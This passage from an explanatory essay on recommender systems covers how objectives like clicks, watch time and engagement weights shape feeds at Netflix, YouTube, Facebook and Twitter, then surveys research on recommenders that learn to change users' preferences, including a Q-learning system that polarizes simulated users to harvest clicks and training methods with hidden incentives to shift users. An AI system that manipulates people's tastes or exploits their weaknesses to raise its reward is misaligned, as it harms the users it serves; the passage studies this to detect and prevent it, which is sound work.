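Netflix responded by adding a little randomness to some recommendations and recording how likely each choice had been. This produced cleaner data, and with careful design any immediate harm to viewers was too small to detect. The engineers also trained on titles that people had found by searching, since the recommender had not suggested those. They revised their offline metrics over a series of live tests.

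Netflix changed its data, models and metrics together, so we can't tell from its experience how many of the failed tests were due to a wrong goal. The company ultimately measures success by retention, meaning whether members keep their subscriptions. Retention is a better measure of satisfaction than a single play, but it is still a proxy, since some people keep paying for a service they hardly use.

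### A toy case

A small calculation shows how accuracy can do harm. Suppose a feed has room for one of two items and shows the one with the higher estimated chance of a click. Users click on item A 10% of the time, and their average satisfaction with it is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Item B has a misleading headline, so users click on it 14% of the time, but their average satisfaction is only 0.3.

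Suppose also that the model's estimate for each item has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that about two thirds of its estimates are within 0.05 of the truth. On average, B's estimate is 0.04 higher than A's. The probability that B's estimate is the higher one is:

$$P(\text{B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.14 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.57) \approx 0.714$$

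Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Mean satisfaction is then 0.714 × 0.3 + 0.286 × 0.8, or about 0.44. A perfect click predictor always picks B, so satisfaction falls to 0.30. But the click rate rises from 12.9% to 14%, so the perfect predictor would win an A/B test that counted only clicks.

Now swap the two satisfaction scores, so that B is the better item and people click on it more because it is better. Nothing about the model or its errors changes, but accuracy now helps:

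| Standard deviation of error | Chance of picking B | Satisfaction if B is clickbait | Satisfaction if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 61% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Real catalogues also contain many items that people neither click on nor like. If the clickbait case also includes an item C, with a 2% chance of a click and a satisfaction of 0, choosing among the three at random gives a mean satisfaction of 0.37. The model with errors of 0.05 picks C only about 2% of the time and reaches 0.43, while the perfect click predictor still gets 0.30. Greater accuracy raises satisfaction as long as it mainly removes bad items, but starts to lower it when the remaining choice is between good items and clickbait. A company could therefore see satisfaction rise with accuracy for years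 before it began to fall.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study with experimental evidence from Netflix, includes a mathematical model in which accuracy helps. Each user has one title that suits them best, but an imprecise recommender often suggests a popular title instead. A more precise recommender sends more people to their own best title, and more people watch something. The model assumes that people choose what to watch by how much they value it, with a boost for whatever the service recommends, so what people watch mostly matches what they like, as in the last column of the table.

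### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's experience before 2012 resembles the clickbait case. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), engineers applied machine learning to recommendations to maximize clicks, and views surged. This was partly because people, such as a viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights, clicked through one disappointing video after another.

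On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, although just as many people visited the site. In a post about the change, YouTube described the result as "less clicking, more watching" and said it now favoured videos that increased a person's total viewing time, including time spent on later videos.

YouTube said that viewing across the site rose immediately, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen. It also reported that the average time per video had risen from 2.96 minutes in March 2011 to 3.95. Viewing could have risen while total time fell if people spent less time looking for something to watch.

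YouTube took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it created more opportunities for revenue. Watch time penalizes deceptive titles, because people leave when they discover the trick, but it counts an hour that someone later regrets the same as an hour well spent. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was developing a measure of "quality watch time", partly to answer criticism that its service was addictive and socially corrosive, but had not decided how it would work. YouTube's metrics also affect how it pays its staff, so a poor metric can misdirect them as well as the software.

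A better model need not lower satisfaction even when it raises engagement much more, as PLUM's live results for long videos showed.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its objective in January 2018. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher, and that it would favour friends and family over publishers. Zuckerberg said that research had linked passive viewing to worse well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

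*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second reason, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Facebook measured the new goal with a point system. A like earned 1 base point, a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, such as a long one, earned 30, whether it was friendly or insulting. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how well the people knew each other.

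In tests that August, time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had become worse. Company researchers found that people considered posts from close connections more meaningful, but also that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured.

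People who wrote posts adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The head of BuzzFeed, a publisher that depended on Facebook for traffic, complained that its staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". Both had an interest in the outcome, but Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. The objective caused these reactions, and a more accurate predictor of comments would probably have strengthened the incentive to write such posts.

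Facebook's staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after the change reduced the spread of false content in early tests. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not launch a broader version if it materially lowered the interactions metric.

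The emoji reactions provide clearer evidence about weights. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces their history using the same collection of documents. From 2017 each reaction, including "angry", counted as much as five likes. Facebook reduced this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. In September 2020 it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

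Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and according to one document, their activity did not change. Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the company made the feed safer by changing a few numbers in a formula, without needing a smaller or less accurate model.

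The formula also had a flaw unrelated to prediction. Facebook demoted posts it considered harmful by cutting their scores, often in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few posts reached a billion, so a post with that score could be cut in half and still be at the top of the feed.

### Twitter's published weights

On March 31, 2023, Twitter released part of its ranking code and separately published its weights. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no other major social media platform had published such a formula before. It had the same form as the one in X's current feed. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* list the main weights:

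| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Reporting the tweet | −369 |

According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023), Twitter counted a retweet twice as much as a like and a reply 27 times as much as a like. An angry argument could therefore score very well, as it could on Facebook, but penalties lowered a tweet's score. For example, if a tweet has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, the likes add 0.05, the replies add 0.135 and the reports subtract 0.369, so the total is negative. A model that could identify the few people likely to report a tweet would keep it away from them, so greater accuracy would improve the feed for those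 users.

Part of Twitter's formula served the company more directly. It doubled the score of a paying subscriber's tweet for people who did not follow the subscriber and quadrupled it for followers. Narayanan cautions that this does not mean two or four times as many views, because reach also depends on how users respond.

### Engagement compared with what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far engagement departed from what users wanted on Twitter in February 2023, about a month before the company published its weights. Neither the weights nor the company memos measure this gap. The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. At the same moment,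 the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and said how the tweet made them feel about each side. Many people took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

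The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, using the spread of people's average ratings for the chronological tweets as the unit. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. These are some of the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
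| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent did not reflect what users said they wanted from political content.

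Milli and colleagues compared one algorithm with a feed that had no engagement ranking. They did not vary the algorithm's accuracy, but their results suggest where each column of the toy table applies. If the pattern holds, a more accurate engagement model would probably please users slightly more on most subjects and less on politics. An average over all tweets would hide the loss on politics.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by scoring the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's, but most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people were in effect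 choosing not to see their own side attacked. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without adding more content from the reader's own side.

The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them. A real platform could look for civil tweets from the other side, which some users might welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling. Longer experiments are needed to show whether their reactions add up to lasting changes in political attitudes.

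### Training models to predict satisfaction

Greater accuracy can help a model pursue a better goal just as much as a worse one. If the company collects the answers, a strong model can learn to predict whether someone will call a video satisfying, regret watching it, or still be using the service in six months. In the clickbait example, a perfect predictor of satisfaction always picks item A and scores 0.8. Surveys could therefore make greater accuracy an advantage, although answers are scarce.

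*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou deals with the scarcity of survey answers. The company asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, watch times and likes would swamp these answers. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the survey answers their own small set of parameters, then trained the main model to rank videos in line with those answers. They report that satisfaction measures improved in a week-long test on about 5% of traffic.

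The question appears only after a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses many people who disliked a video enough to leave at once. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tries to correct bias in satisfaction data and improved on Kuaishou's method in another week-long test, but that test measured "satisfaction" by return visits, viewing time, likes, comments and similar actions. *MTRec* (2025) trains a model to infer whether people were satisfied with what they clicked on, but its main live result is a rise of about 7% in average viewing time. Neither result shows that users would say they were more satisfied.

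Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the company's earlier rule of thumb identified a video as a match, it was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a small model trained on the survey answers. The small model takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, so improvements in predicting behaviour may also improve its predictions of survey answers.

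Meta added the small model's score to its ranking formula and tested the result on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%. Viewers saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular. However, the survey measured interest, and a person can be very interested in a video and still regret watching it.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta sought to measure longer-term value by asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Adding the answers to a model that already used each person's recent activity raised its accuracy in predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%. Answers from other people, who were asked whether a video had been worth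 their time, left accuracy at 78%.

Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a simple logistic regression to predict the answers, and used its predictions to raise or lower videos' scores. In a 14-day test, engagement again improved slightly, with visits per user up 0.03%, while "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6% and reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%. The researchers say two weeks is too short to establish long-run value to users.

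These results don't show that a company could rank a feed mainly by surveys without losing engagement. Meta's systems modestly adjust a score that still depends mostly on predicted behaviour, and larger changes might involve a harder trade-off. Companies also have little reason to deploy or publicize a change that makes users happier but less active, as Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare proposal suggests. When they changed objectives, YouTube accepted fewer views and Facebook accepted less time spent, but each gained on another engagement measure that it had decided to value more.

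Retention also has a weakness as a goal. Viewers' answers about whether a video was worth their time did not help predict who would return, so a feed can bring people back without showing them more of what they consider worthwhile. It might even bring them back by changing what they want.

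## Can a recommender learn to change its users?

If someone watches more and more chess on a video app, the app may have detected a taste the person already had. Or repeated exposure may have strengthened a mild interest, even though nothing in the system's training favoured that change. Or training may have favoured the change, because it is easy to keep chess fans watching, so recommendations that turn people into chess fans lead to more viewing in the long run.

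User tampering means raising future reward by changing what a user wants instead of serving what the user already wants. Turning people into chess fans because doing so increases reward is one example. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software having a concept of manipulation. Training makes a recommendation more common if more reward follows it, and some recommendations may bring more reward because they change people.

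Discovering a taste needs no remedy. A more varied feed may prevent narrowing, but to prevent tampering, engineers would have to change what they reward the system for.

### Amplification in matrix factorization

A recommender can narrow its users' tastes without a deep network. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a simple matrix factorization system. The system scores each item by the usual dot product, *s*, and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(*s*). It shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts the user's vector after each response to improve its predictions.

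If people liked items exactly as often as the system predicted, these adjustments would cancel out on average. Kalimeris and colleagues assume instead that tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends. A user likes an item slightly more often than predicted if its score is positive, and slightly less often if its score is negative:

$$\pi(x) - \sigma(s) = c\,\alpha(s)\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

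Here π(*x*) is the true probability that the user likes item *x*, *c* is the user's sensitivity, from 0 to 1, and α(*s*) is a factor that keeps π(*x*) between 0 and 1. The drift is smaller for extreme scores, because people with firm opinions change them less. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the lowest the researchers simulated, a user likes an item with a score of 0.5 about 69% of the time instead of the predicted 62%.

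The extra likes make the system raise its estimate. The user then likes the item slightly more often than the new estimate, and the cycle continues. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's vector grows longer at every step if the items are varied enough. The vector stays the same only if it is zero, meaning the user has no preferences, and even the slightest preference makes it grow.

In simulations with synthetic items, film ratings and song ratings, the chance that a user would like an item moved towards 100% for items with positive scores and towards 0% for the rest. Even when problematic items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, they took a growing share of recommendations for users whose initial taste leaned towards them. Ordinary items with similar features acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones.

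The drift assumption does most of the work here. Because the user's enthusiasm is always slightly ahead of the system's latest estimate, the system can never catch up. A different assumption gives a milder result. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that people feel a constant pull back to their original opinion. For one user without a social network, who clicks on every recommendation, their formula is:

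$$x_{\text{next}} = \alpha\, x_{\text{original}} + \beta\, x_{\text{now}} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, u$$

Opinions *x* and recommendations *u* run from −1 to 1, and α and β are fixed weights. When both weights are 0.3 and the system always recommends content at 1, a user's opinion settles at about 0.57 if it was originally 0. The opinion returns to 0 if the user stops clicking. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also show that users can limit the change by clicking less whenever their opinions have drifted too far, although this assumes that they notice the drift.

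Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose people for whom borderline nudity made up, on average, more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. They cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for one group of 37,000 and changed nothing for another group of the same size. Over three weeks, people in the first group saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The system had apparently been showing them so much of it that engagement suffered. This doesn't show that the system had changed their tastes, since they may never have wanted so much of it.

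### From the next click to long-term reward

Amplification is a side effect in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, because the system only tries to predict likes accurately. The incentives change when engineers train a system to maximize reward over many steps. This is the usual aim of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns which actions lead to the most reward. The reward to maximize from step *t* onwards is:

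$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each *r* is the reward at one step, such as minutes watched, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose someone would watch a familiar music video for 5 minutes and then leave. They would watch a documentary for only 3 minutes, but it would lead to 20 minutes of similar films at the next step. A system that counts only the current step's reward picks the music video. With a discount of 0.9, the documentary is worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, compared with 5 for the music video, so a system that also counts later rewards picks the documentary. The system earns the same reward whether the documentary revealed an existing interest in the subject or created a new one.

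By the late 2010s, Google researchers were working on recommenders that account for how recommendations affect users' later behaviour. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that most practical recommenders still ignored this effect and estimated immediate engagement. By then, YouTube was using one alternative, which Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. YouTube used it for retrieval, where each of millions of videos is a possible action.

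The system summarizes a person's history in a vector called the user's state and updates it after each event. It then gives each video a probability, much as YouTube's 2016 retrieval network did. Unlike that network, it is trained by weighting each recorded recommendation according to the clicks and watch time that followed, including those from later videos.

Games-playing software can learn by playing millions of practice games, but YouTube has no realistic simulator of its users. Its system has to learn mostly from logs of what other recommenders showed. To correct for their choices, Chen and colleagues multiply each example by this ratio:

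$$\frac{\pi(\text{video} \mid \text{user state})}{\beta(\text{video} \mid \text{user state})}$$

Here π is the new system's probability of choosing the video and β is the older systems' probability. If the older systems showed it 1% of the time and the new system would show it 5% of the time, the example counts five times.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that shows why the correction matters. Ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new system mostly recommends items in the middle, because the best ones hardly appear in the log, and averages 5.5 points, no better than choosing at random. With the correction, it learns to recommend the best item.

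Chen and colleagues correct only for the current recommendation, not the ones that follow, because multiplying many ratios together makes the results unstable. A video therefore gets credit for the viewing that followed it under the older recommenders. This probably makes it harder to learn a long plan in which an early video changes someone and later ones take advantage of the change. But each new version of the recommender adds to the log, so such a plan could still develop gradually over repeated rounds of training.

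Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, said of the algorithm at a conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". The New Statesman quoted the remark and found it sinister. "State" is also the technical term for the vector that represents a user's interests, and Chen was contrasting a change of state with recommending familiar content. Broadening people's tastes can benefit them, but the reward alone cannot distinguish this from tampering with their tastes, because it counts clicks and minutes in both cases.

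### Hidden incentives in short-sighted systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a system only on immediate results can fail to prevent tampering. A click predictor can become more accurate by making better predictions, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. A system trained only on immediate results may well change who its users are and what they want later, but its training ignores those effects, so it normally doesn't learn to improve its accuracy in the second way. Krueger and colleagues looked for changes in the training method that would cause it to do so.

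The first experiment used a simple game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced this behavior.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread in large populations. Learners that had happened to cooperate were still benefiting from it when they were scored, so the procedure copied them. The reward had not changed, and each learner still optimized only for the current round.

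Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service with several types of user. Seeing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. The researchers trained a small one-layer neural network to predict clicks, using both ordinary training and population-based training with 20 learners. Population-based training improved predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly competent before it benefits from shifting its users.

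The researchers say they built both kinds of change into the simulation, so it shows what a training method can do when users are easy to change, but not how easily real readers change.

A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any later benefit from changing its users goes to another learner. This mostly worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

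A company's own A/B tests could have a similar effect to population-based training. Suppose engineers train several click predictors, keep the one whose users are most active a month later, and build the next version from it. Over many rounds, this could produce a model that makes people easier to engage, even though each version was trained only to predict the next click. The effect might be weak, because companies test far fewer versions than a simulation can.

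### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a more exact test for tampering. The test compares the real recommender with the same recommender trained in a hypothetical world where its choices have no effect on what people want later. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real one exploits user tampering. A recommender that changes people by accident does not count as tampering, as long as the change does not affect what it learns to recommend.

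Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to trace the incentive. Designers want the path in which a recommendation leads to a click and the click leads to reward. In a longer path, a recommendation changes a preference, which leads to more clicks and therefore more reward. Designers cannot block this longer path by hiding people's behaviour from the system, because the system cannot learn without observing it.

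A simulation of five people with different politics tested whether an algorithm would find the longer path. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each person, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, and earned one point per click. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other.

Tampering was possible because of a rule that showing a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposite side increased that user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The rule simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

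The algorithm was Q-learning, which learns an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. For users on the left, it developed a strategy with three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses revealed the user's politics.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made the user more left-wing.
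3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

It did the reverse for users on the right. For the centrist, whom the rule did not affect, it recommended what they already liked. The algorithm also used this strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

Showing the strong-left user one right-wing article at the start lowers expected clicks by 0.3, because the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. If the article raises the chance of a click on each of the remaining 29 recommendations by more than 0.3/29, or about one percentage point, the strategy increases total expected clicks.

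But the tampering strategy earned only about as much as a far simpler one, which showed articles at random for the first third of the session and then showed only articles from the most successful source. The simple strategy polarized some users, but only by chance. Q-learning still learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it, so training can produce a harmful strategy even when a less harmful one earns almost the same reward.

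### Penalizing preference shifts

If an incentive to change people is hard to remove, a company could try to predict the change and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. The users follow a theory from economics in which people gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy, while still giving some weight to what they like now. All the users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable near two other points, so that a recommender could get more engagement from people whose tastes moved there.

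In the experiment, a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole session moved people strongly away from their starting tastes and drew them toward similar ones. A short-sighted recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree.

Engagement cannot reveal this problem, because a system scores well if it replaces someone's tastes entirely and then satisfies the new ones. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored each recommendation by the tastes that the person had at the start, and by the tastes that the person would have developed with a random feed. They then trained new versions to maximize the sum of all three scores:

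| Score of recommended items | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Short-sighted, new objective | Reinforcement learning, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted recommender, but its recommendations had no value by the standards that people started with. The new objective fixed this but lowered engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

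A real company cannot observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer on the simulated users' past choices to infer their tastes and predict how a new recommender would change them. The transformer ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the combined score of the most manipulative one, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A company that relied on such estimates might approve a system that changes people more than it expects. The method also needs a correct account of how tastes produce choices, although the predictions held up fairly well when the researchers made it slightly wrong.

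The hardest question is which baseline to compare users against. A random feed can represent life without a recommender, but it isn't neutral because it reflects whatever creators have uploaded. Using people's starting tastes as the baseline would penalize the system for introducing someone to jazz. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They say the first is often better, because good arguments and evidence also change minds.

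Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss another option, building a model of a user's preferences first and then rewarding recommendations by the engagement that this model predicts. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the real user. But someone who developed an interest in politics independently would keep getting a feed based on their old preferences, and updating the model from behaviour would restore the incentive to change the user.

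*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit instead of a penalty. It compares a person's expected preferences *p* under the system with those under a baseline, at each time *t*, and sets a budget *B* for the total difference:

$$\sum_t d\big(p_t^{\text{system}},\, p_t^{\text{baseline}}\big) \le B$$

A further limit caps how much preferences may shift in a single step. This allows gradual change but not large or sudden shifts. Somebody still has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget. According to the proposal, the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so a single setting for billions of users would be hard to justify.

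### Values and irrationalities

A recommender can also take advantage of people without changing them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only people's weaknesses can get their attention by exploiting those weaknesses, while one that knows only their values has to offer something they value.

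Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a choice reflects what someone values or is a mistake. Someone who watches a series until two in the morning may love it or may be unable to resist cliffhangers, and the log is the same in both cases. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning people's values requires extra assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

They illustrate the danger with a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user finishes it is:

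$$P(\text{finish}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

The distance Δ*R* measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and Δ*p* measures how far its tricks are from the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ*R*², which does not depend on the tricks. A benefit of zero means that the video was exactly as good as doing something else.

Suppose one video has squared distances of 0.05 for preferences and 0.5 for tricks. The user will finish it 58% of the time and gains 5 points from it. A second video has squared distances of 0.2 and 0.1. The user will finish it 74% of the time and loses 10 points, but the recommender picks this one.

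Across 150 simulated users, a recommender given both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of videos but left them about 2.4 points worse off on average. With one that always picked the video closest to their preferences, they finished only 46% but gained about 3 points. The systems that started with less information and maximized finished videos also left users worse off. The one given only preferences did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned users' weaknesses from their behaviour. The one given only weaknesses did the most harm at first, then did less as it learned their preferences.

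This supports Gorman and Armstrong's ranking only for the early period. Every system that maximized finished videos moved towards the same harmful result, whatever information it started with. The objective had a larger and more lasting effect than the starting information, since a system with full information still benefited people if its goal was to satisfy their preferences. The model also assumes that engineers can tell preferences and tricks apart, which Gorman and Armstrong say cannot be done from behaviour alone.

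### Does scale make tampering more likely?

None of the simulated tampering required a large model. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning without a neural network, and Krueger and colleagues' news recommender had a single layer. Kalimeris and colleagues' results for amplification were consistent when they changed the length of the vectors. In these small simulations, the outcome depended on the objective, the training method and how easily the users shifted.

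Real people are much harder to predict, so scale could matter. A system would have to use noisy data to detect which recommendations change which people. Longer histories contain more examples of what people watched before their tastes changed, and a more detailed model of the user can identify the people who respond most. Both also help a system serve people well, so neither shows that the system is tampering with them.

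A longer horizon makes smaller shifts worthwhile. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, with 30 recommendations, one opposing article had to raise later click rates by about one percentage point to be worth showing. With 300 recommendations and little discounting, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Engineers set the horizon through the objective, and they can make it long or short for a model of any size.

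Most of the newest generative recommenders do not appear to plan far ahead, even when trained with reinforcement learning. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that Kuaishou's OneRec uses reinforcement learning to match the scores of another model, the ranker, rather than to optimize long-term reward. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning is still rare in web-scale recommenders, partly because converting an existing system is costly and risky.

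Netflix considered full reinforcement learning but chose a simpler method, which it found cheaper and easier to maintain. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker built on a language model and trained with more weight on the kinds of viewing that separate reward models associate with long-term satisfaction. The ranker does not learn a sequence of steps that would change a viewer. It could still indirectly favour recommendations that change people, if the viewing that forms habits also predicts who will stay.

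Matveev and colleagues have built a music recommender that does look ahead, maximizing likes and listening over a whole session. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a like 22 songs later counts for less than a tenth of a like now. This leaves room to influence someone's mood during an evening, but gives almost no reward for reshaping their taste over a year.

One part of their system does use computing power directly for planning. A second model, trained to imitate listeners' responses, simulates what might happen after each candidate song, and the system picks the song with the highest predicted total reward. More computation raised the predicted rewards without any retraining, but these predictions come from tests on stored data, so some of the gain may come from errors in the simulated listener. If the simulation were accurate and looked much further ahead, the same method could find recommendations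 that increase the reward by changing the listener.

We don't know how often recommenders on real platforms learn to change their users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice, and newer work such as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's is still theoretical. Krauth notes that most research on recommenders treats their environment as static, so it cannot examine whether they change their users. Some experiments on X have found that a feed changes attitudes, but they do not show that the algorithm learned to recommend posts because of that effect.

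A platform could look for tampering by training two versions of a recommender on the same data, one for immediate reward and one for reward over several months, and assigning users to them at random. At the end of the trial, it would give everyone the same varied selection of items and compare what the two groups chose. If the groups' tastes differed, and the long-term group had moved towards whatever earns the platform more, that would be much stronger evidence of tampering than any simulation. Repeating the test with a small and a large model would show whether model size increases the effect.

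## What do experiments on real users show?

Field experiments, which randomly assign people to different feeds, can show how much a feed changes real people, which simulations of user tampering cannot. Most of the large experiments concern politics, and their results can look contradictory. Switching off the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching on X's algorithm in 2023 made users' opinions more conservative.

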